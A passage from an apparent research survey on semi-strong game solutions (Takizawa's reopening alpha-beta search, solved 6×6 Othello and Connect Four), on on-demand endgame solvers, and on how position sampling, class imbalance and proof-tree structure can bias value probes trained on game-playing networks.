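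The reverse implications do not hold. In the tic-tac-toe example, a weak solution could let X block instead of taking a win. A semi-strong solution rules this out in any position that X reaches by canonical moves, because the canonical move there must win. It can still omit positions reached when both players deviate, which a strong solution must include.

Takizawa also describes the values in R_first as a strong solution of a smaller game, in which the first player can only play the canonical move. This doesn't make them easy to compute, because the rules of the smaller game depend on the canonical moves. To find those moves, a solver has to show that the alternatives are no better, and most of the alternatives lead outside R.

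For the same reason, the finished table may not contain the value of every move. When the free agent is to move, all the next positions are in R, so a researcher can look up the value of each one. When the optimal agent is to move, only the canonical move is certain to lead to a position in the table. A researcher who needs to know how much worse each inferior move is would have to compute many of those values separately.

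### Reopening the search window

Ordinary alpha-beta search stops searching B as soon as it finds the draw at B1, because Max already has a draw from A. But B is in R, so a semi-strong solution needs its exact value. Takizawa's reopening alpha-beta method resets alpha and beta to the lowest and highest possible values whenever the search enters a position whose exact value it needs. Its next steps depend on how the game reached that position.

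| Position | Treatment of the moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both players have made only canonical moves | Finds an exact value for every move | Exact value and canonical move |
| One player has deviated, and the optimal agent is to move | Finds an exact value for the best move and shows that the others are no better | Exact value and canonical move |
| One player has deviated, and the free agent is to move | Finds an exact value for every move | Exact value |
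| Both players have deviated | Uses ordinary alpha-beta search with cutoffs | A bound is enough |

At B, Max has deviated and Min is the optimal agent. The search finds the draw at B1, then uses a null window to check whether B2 is better for Min. It is, so the search examines B2 again with the stronger requirement, and B2 replaces B1 as the best move. If B2 had only equalled B1, the search would have kept B1, because it breaks ties in favor of the move it tried first.

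Even in R, the search can stop early if the optimal agent's best move reaches the top of the scale, which on the WDL scale means a win. It can't stop early at the free agent's turns, because the free agent might choose any of the remaining moves.

To estimate the cost, suppose each position has b moves and the game lasts d plies. At depth k, R contains roughly b^(k/2) positions. Showing that the alternatives are no better takes an ordinary alpha-beta search of the remaining d − k plies, or about b^((d−k)/2) positions each time. Multiplying these gives b^(d/2) for each depth, and there are d depths, so the total is of order

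d·b^(d/2)

Ordinary alpha-beta search examines about b^(d/2) positions with perfect move ordering, so a semi-strong solution takes more work by a factor of order d. Takizawa proves this under the usual simplifying assumptions: the search always tries the best move first, no two moves are equally good, and no position can arise in more than one way.

Takizawa's formulas also give exact counts. For a game with ten moves per position and six plies, the search examines 29,701 of the million final positions, compared with 1,999 for the minimal proof. That is about 15 times as many, although the game lasts only six plies, so a game's depth isn't a reliable guide to the actual ratio.

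The last assumption fails in real games, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. A solver normally reuses the stored value when it reaches a position again, but here an exact value isn't always enough. The solver may have first reached the position while refuting a bad move, without finding exact values for the positions that follow it. If it reaches the position again inside R, it has to search from there again to find those values.

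### The sizes of two semi-strong solutions

Takizawa used this method to solve 6×6 Othello on a workstation with 128 GB of memory. The solution gives exact disc margins, with any empty squares counted for the winner. Takizawa also tried to list every reachable position, but ran out of storage after listing those with 25 of the 36 discs on the board.

Connect Four had already been strongly solved, so Takizawa set out to measure how large a semi-strong solution would be if the search always tried the best move first. Böck's table supplied the win/draw/loss values during the search. When moves tied, the search chose columns nearer the centre, then those on the left.

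| Positions | 6×6 Othello | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a weak solution | 1,339,211,721 | 96,450,672 |
| In the usable semi-strong table | 97,252,321 | 342,134,570 |
| Needed only to check the semi-strong proof | 42,889,981,900 | 157,309,404 |
| Reachable from the start | More than 4,473,922,545,824 | 4,531,985,219,092 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. The Othello counts treat symmetrical positions as one and leave out positions where the player has to pass, while the Connect Four counts include mirror images and finished games. The similar totals in the last row are a coincidence, because the Othello count is unfinished.

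Among Othello positions with at most 25 discs, the usable table contains about one in 470,000. In Connect Four, it contains about one in 13,000 of all reachable positions. The share is much larger at the start of the game:

| Discs on the Connect Four board | In the table | Reachable | Share in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| 2 | 13 | 49 | 27% |
| 8 | 2,117 | 184,275 | 1.1% |
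| 16 | 247,668 | 394,591,391 | 0.06% |
| 24 | 6,816,505 | 60,830,813,459 | 0.01% |
| 32 | 26,253,679 | 488,906,447,183 | 0.005% |

The 13 positions with two discs come from two overlapping groups of seven. If the first player is the optimal agent and starts in the centre, the second player has seven replies. If the second player is the optimal agent, each of the seven first moves has one canonical reply. One position is in both groups.

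The usable Othello table contains fewer positions than the search for a weak solution examined, although it supports a stronger guarantee. The weak count is larger because it includes every position the search examined, even if it found only a bound there. Takizawa suggests that Othello itself widens the gap, because a player who is ahead often has many moves good enough for a cutoff but few that win by the largest possible margin, and a player who is behind often has few legal moves. The table therefore branches less than the search.

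A researcher who only wants labels can use the table without the positions needed to check the proof. The table contains 0.23 percent of the positions in the full semi-strong search for Othello and 68.5 percent for Connect Four. The Connect Four share is higher partly because the values were coarser and the move ordering was perfect. The public files for 6×6 Othello total 138.4 GB.

A 2014 workshop paper by Yen and colleagues had already reported a strong solution of 6×6 Othello, computed on volunteers' machines. According to Takizawa, only the paper is public, so other researchers can't look up the solution's values or check how many positions it covered.

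### How far to trust the comparison

These counts measure the size of a solution and understate the work of finding one. In the Othello experiment, a separate alpha-beta search found the canonical move at each position before the main search examined it, and Takizawa did not count the positions those separate searches examined. The count for the weak solution also excludes some preliminary searches. The semi-strong search examined 32 times as many positions as the weak one, but the ratio of their running times could be quite different.

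Takizawa notes that a ratio of 32 is consistent with the predicted extra factor of order d, since a game of 6×6 Othello has at most 32 moves. This is weak evidence for the formula, because in Connect Four, which can last 42 plies, the ratio was only 5.2.

The Connect Four figures depend on perfect move ordering, taken from a table that already contained the value of every position. A solver without that table would often try an inferior move first and search more positions. The experiment therefore gives roughly a lower bound on the size of the search. It doesn't show that a semi-strong solution would have needed only 1/9,000 of the computation that Böck's strong one did.

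Tie-breaking also affects the results. WDL values are so coarse that many moves are equally good, and Takizawa ran each experiment once, with one rule for choosing among them. A different rule would have put different positions in R, possibly many more or many fewer. Two correct semi-strong solutions of the same game can therefore cover different positions, although any position they share must have the same value in both.

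### Solving late Othello positions on demand

A researcher can also find a position's exact value by solving it on demand. In Othello this becomes practical about halfway through the game, because every move fills a square and shortens the remaining search. This works however the game reached the position, so a solver can label late positions that a semi-strong table leaves out.

Othello programmers measure solving speed with a set of endgame problems called the FFO suite. In tests, the program Egaroucid solved 20 of these positions in 20.7 seconds on a desktop processor, an average of about one second each. Edax 4.5.5 took 22.8 seconds. Most of the positions have between 20 and 30 empty squares, and one has 34.

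Results for an older version of Egaroucid, on an older processor, show the time for each position:

| Empty squares | Positions | Time per position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.13 s |
| 22–23 | 4 | 0.20–0.32 s |
| 24–25 | 4 | 0.25–1.8 s |
| 26–27 | 4 | 1.7–6.6 s |
| 28–30 | 6 | 7.6–56 s |
| 34 | 1 | 0.13 s |

The position with 34 empty squares took so little time because the player to move can win all 64 squares. No higher score is possible, so the search could stop once it had proved that result.

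At the average speeds in this table, labeling 100,000 positions with 24 or 25 empty squares would take about a day, and labeling the same number with 28 to 30 would take more than three weeks. The newer version was nearly four times as fast on the same processor. These estimates are rough because they rest on a few test positions, which may be harder or easier than those in a given study.

Each of these searches found the exact margin. A search for only the WDL value can use a narrower window and is usually faster. This helps explain why the searches in the 8×8 proof were manageable even though they started from 36 empty squares. They took about a billion positions each, while the older version of Egaroucid needed 14 billion to find the exact score of one drawn position with 29 empty squares.

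The improvement since the 1990s is large. When the programmer Joel Feinstein was working on 6×6 Othello, his program usually took a day to find the WDL value of a position with 29 empty squares. On the 8×8 board, it could handle only 25 to 27 empty squares.

### Solving Connect Four positions on demand

Connect Four solvers are fast enough to solve any position in the game, taking a few minutes for the empty board and seconds for positions after ply 8. For labeling many positions, Thill's Python library *bitbully* returns exact scores, generates random positions and can use stored opening values.

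Solvers are more important on larger boards, where a complete table may not exist. Böck counted 161,965,120,344,045 positions on the 7×7 board, about 36 times as many as on the standard one. Tromp weakly solved boards whose width and height add up to less than 16, and Christophe Steininger has extended this to boards with a sum of 16. A weak solution of such a board leaves most positions without a value, but a solver can still compute the values of those near the end of the game.

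### When a solver amounts to a strong solution

A strong solution doesn't have to store every value, as Tromp's small database for Connect Four shows. A solver counts as one if it can solve even the hardest position in the game, not just the average one, within Allis's time limit.

6×6 Othello may meet this condition. *Perfect play in 6x6 Othello from two alternative starting positions* describes Feinstein's 1993 solutions, which examined about 40 billion positions for one starting arrangement and 100 billion for the other. The first search took two weeks and the second took five. Egaroucid searches about 700 million positions per second on the 8×8 board. A 6×6 program of the same speed would finish Feinstein's searches in about one minute and two and a half minutes, which is within Allis's limit. Some other early positions could be harder, so this doesn't prove that every position is within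 reach. If they all are, the main advantage of Takizawa's table is that looking up a value is much faster than searching for it.

8×8 Othello is far from meeting the condition. In the 8×8 proof, settling one position with 50 empty squares required searching about 6 × 10^14 positions on average. At the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, this would take one 3 GHz core about six months. A solver can therefore cover only the later part of the game, and how early it can start depends on how long the researcher is willing to wait.

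The late part of Othello is nevertheless closed under legal moves, like the endgames in a chess tablebase. A researcher with enough computing time to solve any position with at most 24 empty squares has the equivalent of a strong solution of that part, without storing it. This coverage is complete only if the solver finishes every search. Of the two test positions with 29 empty squares, one took 7.6 seconds to solve and the other took 56, so a 30-second limit would have left the second unsolved.

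## Where value probes can be run, and how the choice of positions biases them

Researchers have compared the outputs of game-playing networks with exact values, and they have trained probes on such networks' activations, but no published study seems to have trained a probe to predict exact values. The comparisons cover only the moves a network chooses or the values it outputs, and the probes predict other things, such as which piece stands on a square. Most advice about training value probes on exact labels therefore has to be inferred from related results.

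### Outputs scored against exact values

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained networks to play Connect Four using AlphaZero's method, which chooses each move by a Monte Carlo tree search that uses the network to explore promising continuations. They compared the chosen moves with those of Pons's solver. In 60 games of self-play, 78.5 percent of the moves matched. On 56 positions reached by random moves, 58.9 percent matched, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because the sample was small. Another version, which also learned from the solver's best moves during training, matched 84.9 percent of the time in self-play and 76.8 percent on the random positions.

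These scores understate how often the programs keep the right result, because the solver accepts only the fastest win or the slowest loss. In one game that Kong and colleagues print in full, the solver rejects 8 of the 39 moves, but only 5 of those 8 change the WDL value.

Labeling every position in the same game with the game's outcome would give 21 wrong labels out of 39. The first player gave up a winning position on the opening move but eventually won. According to the solver's scores, the first player was winning in 18 positions, the second player was winning in 12, and 9 were draws. Over all 60 games, the player to move was in a losing position in 814 positions and went on to win from 117 of them, or 14.4 percent.

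Garrido Merchán checked a different kind of network, whose weights a language model wrote directly, without any training. One of these networks plays the chess ending of king and rook against king, and another plays king and queen against king. Garrido Merchán computed tables for both endings by retrograde analysis and tested each network on every legal position where it was to move, 175,168 for the rook and 144,508 for the queen.

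| Test | Rook network | Queen network |
|---|---|---|
| Gives mate when mate in one is available | 84.9% | 100% |
| Chooses a move that brings mate closer | 7.0% | 39.1% |
| Wins a complete game against the toughest defence | 0.57% | 9.1% |

A researcher who sampled only positions one move from mate would have thought that both networks played these endings well.

Garrido Merchán tested the networks for standard Connect Four and Othello only in games against other programs, on the grounds that neither game is solved. This is wrong for Connect Four, since Böck's table covers the standard board. Pons's solver could have checked a sample of the Connect Four network's moves exactly.

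*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) reports the largest comparison with exact values. It tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, on nine types of ending with three or four pieces. The test used every distinct position in which the player to move had a win or a draw and could spoil it. With king and queen against king and rook, the strong network's first choice without search spoiled the result in 4,011 of 1,579,833 positions, or 0.25 percent. A search of 400 simulations per move reduced this to 46.

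The network's average error rate was low, but it was higher for rare kinds of positions. The network spoiled about 2 percent of the draws, which make up only 3.4 percent of the positions in that ending. It also erred more often at distances to mate that few positions have. Haque's 2021 master's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection*, extended the tests to five pieces.

Haque and colleagues left the accuracy of Leela's value output to future work, but one of their examples shows that it can rank positions wrongly. The value output was higher after a move that throws away a win (0.91) than after a move that keeps it (0.85). Their set contains no lost positions, because a player in a lost position cannot make the result worse. Lost positions would have to be added before anyone could use the set for a value probe.

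*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* scores networks' value outputs by their average distance from the exact values. It compares AlphaZero with approximate value iteration (AVI), which trains a network to match the best value it can find by looking one ply ahead. The Connect Four test used 1,500 positions from random play and 1,500 from games in which Pons's solver played itself with occasional random moves. The 7×7 Hex test used 445 positions from random play, labeled by the solver MoHex. AVI had the lower error on all three sets of positions.

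Part of this gap may come from the methods' different training targets. AVI's network learns to predict an estimate of the result under perfect play, while AlphaZero's learns to predict the outcome of games between imperfect players who deliberately explore. More accurate values didn't guarantee better results. In head-to-head Connect Four games, AVI, which looks only one ply ahead, lost narrowly to the AlphaZero version with the largest search.

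The study also trained AVI on Othello and 9×9 Go, but without a practical exact solver for these games, it could only test AVI in matches against another program, MiniZero. The match results show which program is stronger, but not how far either is from perfect play.

Some errors can be found without labels. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations of positions that must have related values, such as a position and its mirror image, using 400,000 positions from a database of games. If two evaluations are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but consistent evaluations may both be wrong.

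### Probes trained on other labels

The best-known probes of game-playing networks predict the state of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studies a network trained on lists of Othello moves and never shown a board. Linear probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty only slightly better than the same probes on a network with random weights. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports much better results for chess, measured by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed pieces and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Linear probes scored at least 0.97 for every type of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 on networks with random weights.

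Value probes need the same control. An untrained network's activations still contain information about its input, so a probe can do fairly well on them.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) trained probes on chess puzzles that Leela solves. The probes were trained to predict the third move of the solution, counting both players' moves, from Leela's activations before the first move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the analysis on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though the correct move is its first choice at some intermediate layer. The probes could still predict the third move.

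In 97 percent of these failures, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. Scoring only a network's moves can therefore miss information the network contains.

Both studies use solution moves as labels. In 45.6 percent of the failed puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate, which proves the position is a win if the defender has no better reply. But the player to move wins in all of them, and a value probe also needs drawn and lost positions.

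| Network and game | Positions | Labels | What the study examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style, Connect Four | Own games and random starts | Exact | Moves |
| AVI and AlphaZero, Connect Four and Hex | Random play, plus near-perfect play in Connect Four | Exact | Value outputs and moves |
| AVI, Othello and 9×9 Go | Games against MiniZero | None, only match results | Moves |
| Hand-written, two chess endings | All legal positions with the network to move | Exact | Moves |
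| Leela, chess endings | All won and drawn positions where a mistake is possible | Exact | Moves |
| Leela, consistency checks | Database games and artificial positions | None | Evaluations after search |
| Leela, chess puzzles | Puzzles with one clear solution | Solution moves | Activations |
| Move-sequence networks, Othello and chess | Positions from lists of moves | Contents of each square | Activations |

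None of the probes in the last two rows used an engine's value estimates as labels. A study of middlegame values would mostly have to use them, because hardly any middlegame positions have a proven value.

### What a probe can learn from a proof tree

In a minimal proof of a forced win, the value for the player to move depends only on whose turn it is. Connect Four shows how easily a probe can pick this up. The networks in the AVI study receive the board as two lists of 42 cells, one marking the discs of the player to move and the other the opponent's. On the first player's turns both players have the same number of discs, and on the second player's turns the opponent has one more. Therefore

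ŷ = 1 + 2 × (own discs − opponent's discs)

equals +1 whenever the first player is to move and −1 whenever the second player is. This is a linear formula of the same form as the simplest probe. In a proof that the first player wins, it gets every label right, although it ignores where the discs are.

Holding back some of the positions as a test set would not reveal the problem, because the rule holds for them too. The formula fails only on positions from elsewhere. On an equal mix of unfinished positions from plies 20 and 21 of Böck's table, it would be right 52 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for always predicting a win for the player to move.

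Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in Chomp, where players take turns choosing a square of a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top left square loses. The first player can force a win from the full 10×11 board. The version trained with the solver's help played 60 games there without a mistake, producing 1,586 positions. In exactly half of these, 793, the player to move is in a lost position, and that player is always the second player.

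The ordinary version made mistakes as both the first and the second player. In its games, the first player was to move in 490 won positions and the second player in 531, so whose turn it was no longer determined the value. Labels taken from an agent's own games can become more misleading as the agent plays better.

In the proof of a drawn game, the tree of Max's strategy contains no losses for Max. Its exact labels, given for the player to move, are therefore wins or draws on Max's turns and losses or draws on Min's, so a probe can rule out one of the three results just by detecting whose turn it is.

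Adding the tree of Min's strategy supplies positions that Max loses, but a probe can then predict a position's value partly from which tree it came from. In the checkers proof, lower bounds for Black come from positions that follow the drawing move 09-13, while many upper bounds come from positions that follow Black's other first moves. Early in the game, a probe could partly separate these two groups by which piece Black moved first.

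A semi-strong solution has a similar weakness, because each half of its certified region contains only positions reached when one player makes no mistakes. No study has measured how much any of these patterns would inflate a trained probe's score.

### Random positions and the agent's own games

A strong solution lets the researcher choose the positions, which removes the bias of the proof but not the advantage of the player to move. According to Böck's figures, that player wins 73 percent of the unfinished positions at ply 20 and 67 percent at ply 21.

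How a probe can use this depends on whose viewpoint the label takes. The table below shows how often the best simple guess is right for a forced-win proof and for an equal mix of those two plies.

| Positions | Label says whether the first player wins | Label says whether the player to move wins |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a first-player win | Always guess a win: 100% | Guess from the turn: 100% |
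| Unfinished positions at plies 20 and 21 | Guess from the turn: 70% | Always guess a win: 70% |

Changing the viewpoint only replaces one shortcut with another, so a probe that reaches 70 percent on the mixed positions may have learned nothing about the board.

"Random positions" can also mean different things. A uniform sample from Böck's table consists mostly of nearly full boards. The AVI study draws its "uniform" set from games of random moves. These games tend to end quickly, which would make the set largely early positions, so the study sampled evenly across groups defined by the number of moves played and the number remaining. Equal probe scores on "random" positions may therefore come from very different tests.

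Positions from the agent's own games are closer to those the network was trained on, which makes them a natural choice for studying what it has learned. But they cover only the openings the agent tends to play, and neighbouring positions in a game are almost identical. In the Connect Four game described earlier, the first player is winning in all of the last 17 positions. If a researcher divided these at random between training and test sets, the probe could score well by recognising the game. Keeping all positions from a game in the same set avoids this, and removing positions that occur in both sets helps when the agent repeats its openings.

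Random starts can be harder or easier for an agent than the positions in its own games. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the version trained with the solver's help made no mistakes in its own games but missed a best move in 6 of 35 won positions from random starts. On the 9×10 board, it chose a best move 94.8 percent of the time in its own games and in all 34 positions from random starts. These samples are small, but the results differ in direction, so neither test can replace the other.

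### Balancing the classes

The simplest remedy is to take equal numbers of wins, draws and losses at each ply. Connect Four has no passes, so the number of discs determines whose turn it is, as Takizawa notes. Balancing within each ply therefore removes both the stage of the game and the turn as clues. There are enough positions to do this. At ply 20, draws make up only 2.2 percent of the unfinished positions, but that is still 122 million.

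Other games need finer groups. Othello players sometimes have to pass, so the number of discs doesn't always determine whose turn it is, and a researcher should balance by both. In chess endings, the pieces alone often predict the result, so the researcher has to balance results within each material class and for each player to move. Some classes have too few draws or losses to balance and are better left out, because a probe could score well on them from the piece counts alone.

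Balancing the classes in a sample changes what a probe's score means. At ply 20, 73.3 percent of the unfinished positions are wins for the player to move, 24.5 percent are losses and 2.2 percent are draws. A probe that recognised 90 percent of the wins, 60 percent of the losses and 30 percent of the draws would score 60 percent on a balanced sample, where guessing gets 33 percent. On a uniform sample from the same ply, it would score 81 percent, where always guessing a win gets 73 percent. A paper that reports the accuracy for each class lets readers work out both scores.

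Balancing positions by difficulty can still leave their results unbalanced. For example, the AVI study includes groups of Connect Four positions with at most 14 moves played and fewer than 28 remaining under perfect play. These groups cannot contain draws, because a drawn game fills all 42 cells and so would have at least 28 moves remaining.

Even in a balanced sample, a probe can rely on shortcuts. For example, a player who can complete a line of four on the current move wins, and the probe may do little more than detect such threats. Reporting accuracy separately for positions with an immediate win would show how much they contribute to the overall result.

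The probe's score also needs something to be compared with. Four simple controls would rule out most of the uninteresting explanations:

- a probe that receives only the ply and the player to move
- a probe that receives the raw board
- a probe on the same network with random weights
- the network's own value output, rescaled to fit the training labels

The rescaling in the last control matters because a value output can be too high by the same amount everywhere and still rank every move correctly. A probe fitted to exact labels corrects such an offset automatically. Without the rescaling, readers could mistake that correction for evidence of hidden knowledge.

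### Using bounds

In a drawn game, proven bounds alone can't train a useful value probe. If the probe is penalised only when its prediction falls outside the proven range, predicting 0 for every position incurs no penalty from the bounds, because "at least a draw" allows any value from 0 to +1 and "at most a draw" allows any value from −1 to 0. Only positions proven to be exact wins or losses would penalise that prediction.

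Asking a coarser question doesn't necessarily produce two classes. For the seven checkers positions after Black's first move, the published proof shows that Black has at least a draw after 09-13, but doesn't settle whether this holds for the other six. It also shows that Black has at most a draw in all seven. For both questions, the only known answers are yes.

The coarser question is useful only if the data also contain enough exact losses, at the same stage of the game and with the same player to move. The checkers databases could supply these losses for positions with up to ten pieces, but they also give exact values for every other position in that range, so the bounds add nothing there.

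The solved Othello positions with 36 empty squares should not need this remedy, since their WDL values should be exact. But they were selected for the proof, so balancing the results would not make them typical of Othello positions in general.

### Solving a sample, or moving to a smaller game

Choosing positions first and solving them afterwards, as the AVI study did to obtain its labels, avoids the proof's selection of positions. With a stored table of openings, Pons's solver took less than a second for every Connect Four position, and usually less than a tenth of a second. MoHex was slower, solving most 7×7 Hex positions in under a minute on average, so the Hex sample was much smaller.

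A time limit on the solver brings back bias, because the positions it fails to finish are probably the hard ones. Suppose it solves 900 of 1,000 sampled positions and the probe is right on 810 of those. A paper could report 90 percent accuracy, but accuracy on the full sample could be anywhere from 81 to 91 percent. If many positions time out, sampling from later in the game, where the solver can finish every search, is better than keeping only the positions it solved.

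In a smaller game, a researcher can probe every position, but the network is a different one and can perform very differently. Garrido Merchán's hand-written network for a Connect Four board with four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins, achieved the exact value from all 104,399 unfinished positions. The network for the standard board used many of the same rules but lost all 800 games against a program that searched only four plies ahead.

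Much of the difference comes from a table of 751 exceptions built into the small-board network, which has no equivalent in the standard network. Similarly, a network trained on a small game might memorise much of it, while one trained on a large game would have to generalise. A probe could then succeed on both networks for different reasons, or only on the small-game one. Small games are still useful for checking that a probing method works at all.

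### From endgames to earlier play

No study has tested whether a value probe trained on chess tablebase positions works in the middlegame, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. Endgame values often depend on features such as the distance between a king and a passed pawn, which matter much less when the board is full. A probe that relied on these features would fail in the middlegame even if the network represented middlegame values well.

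Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, note that Leela supports endgame tablebases. If tablebase results also influenced its training data, the network learned exact values for endgames but only game outcomes for earlier positions. Its activations might then track perfect play in endgames and practical chances earlier in the game.

A researcher can test for a decline in accuracy where exact labels exist, by training the probe on positions with up to five pieces and testing it on six, then seven, and then the eight-piece positions that have tables. If accuracy falls with each added piece, the probe is unlikely to be reliable at 20. Level accuracy would be encouraging, but the step from 8 pieces to 20 is much larger than any the test covers.

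Connect Four allows a full test of whether a probe trained on late positions also works on early ones, because both have exact labels. A researcher could train the probe on positions from ply 28 onwards and test it on positions from plies 8 to 20. Training a second probe directly on the early positions would help explain a failure. If the second probe succeeds where the first fails, the network represents early values but encodes them differently. If both fail, a linear probe cannot read the value in those positions. In Othello, a researcher could train a probe on positions with at most 24 empty squares and test it on the solved positions with 36, but would need to account for how the proof selected them.

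This second test isn't possible for chess middlegames, because too few have exact labels to train on. Forced checkmates provide some labels, but only for tactical positions that one side is winning. Proven results for local fights in Go cover more varied boards, but they show whether a group lives rather than who wins the game.

A good average score can also hide failures on particular kinds of positions. Zhou and Riis present chess positions in which Leela has trouble finding the winning move because the result depends on parity, meaning whether some number of moves is odd or even. They chose these positions to demonstrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. A random sample of tablebase positions might contain very few like them, or none, so a probe could score well even if it fails on them.

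If a probe beats the controls on unseen balanced positions, the network's activations carry information about the exact value, at least for positions sampled the same way. This does not show that the network uses the information to choose its moves. Jenner and colleagues tested whether a network uses information about future moves by replacing the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measuring how much the probability of the correct move changed. A similar intervention could test whether the network uses the direction that a value probe finds, but it would show an effect only for the positions tested.

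Where exact values are unknown, researchers can compare a probe's predictions with an engine's estimates, but this doesn't show which is right when they differ. Researchers can also test the probe without estimates by using the minimax rule, which says that a position's value equals the best value the player to move can reach in one move. If the probe's predictions for a position and the positions one move later break this rule, at least one of them is wrong. This test works even in the middlegame. Passing it proves much less, since a probe that predicted a draw for every unfinished position would fail only where the next move could end the game.
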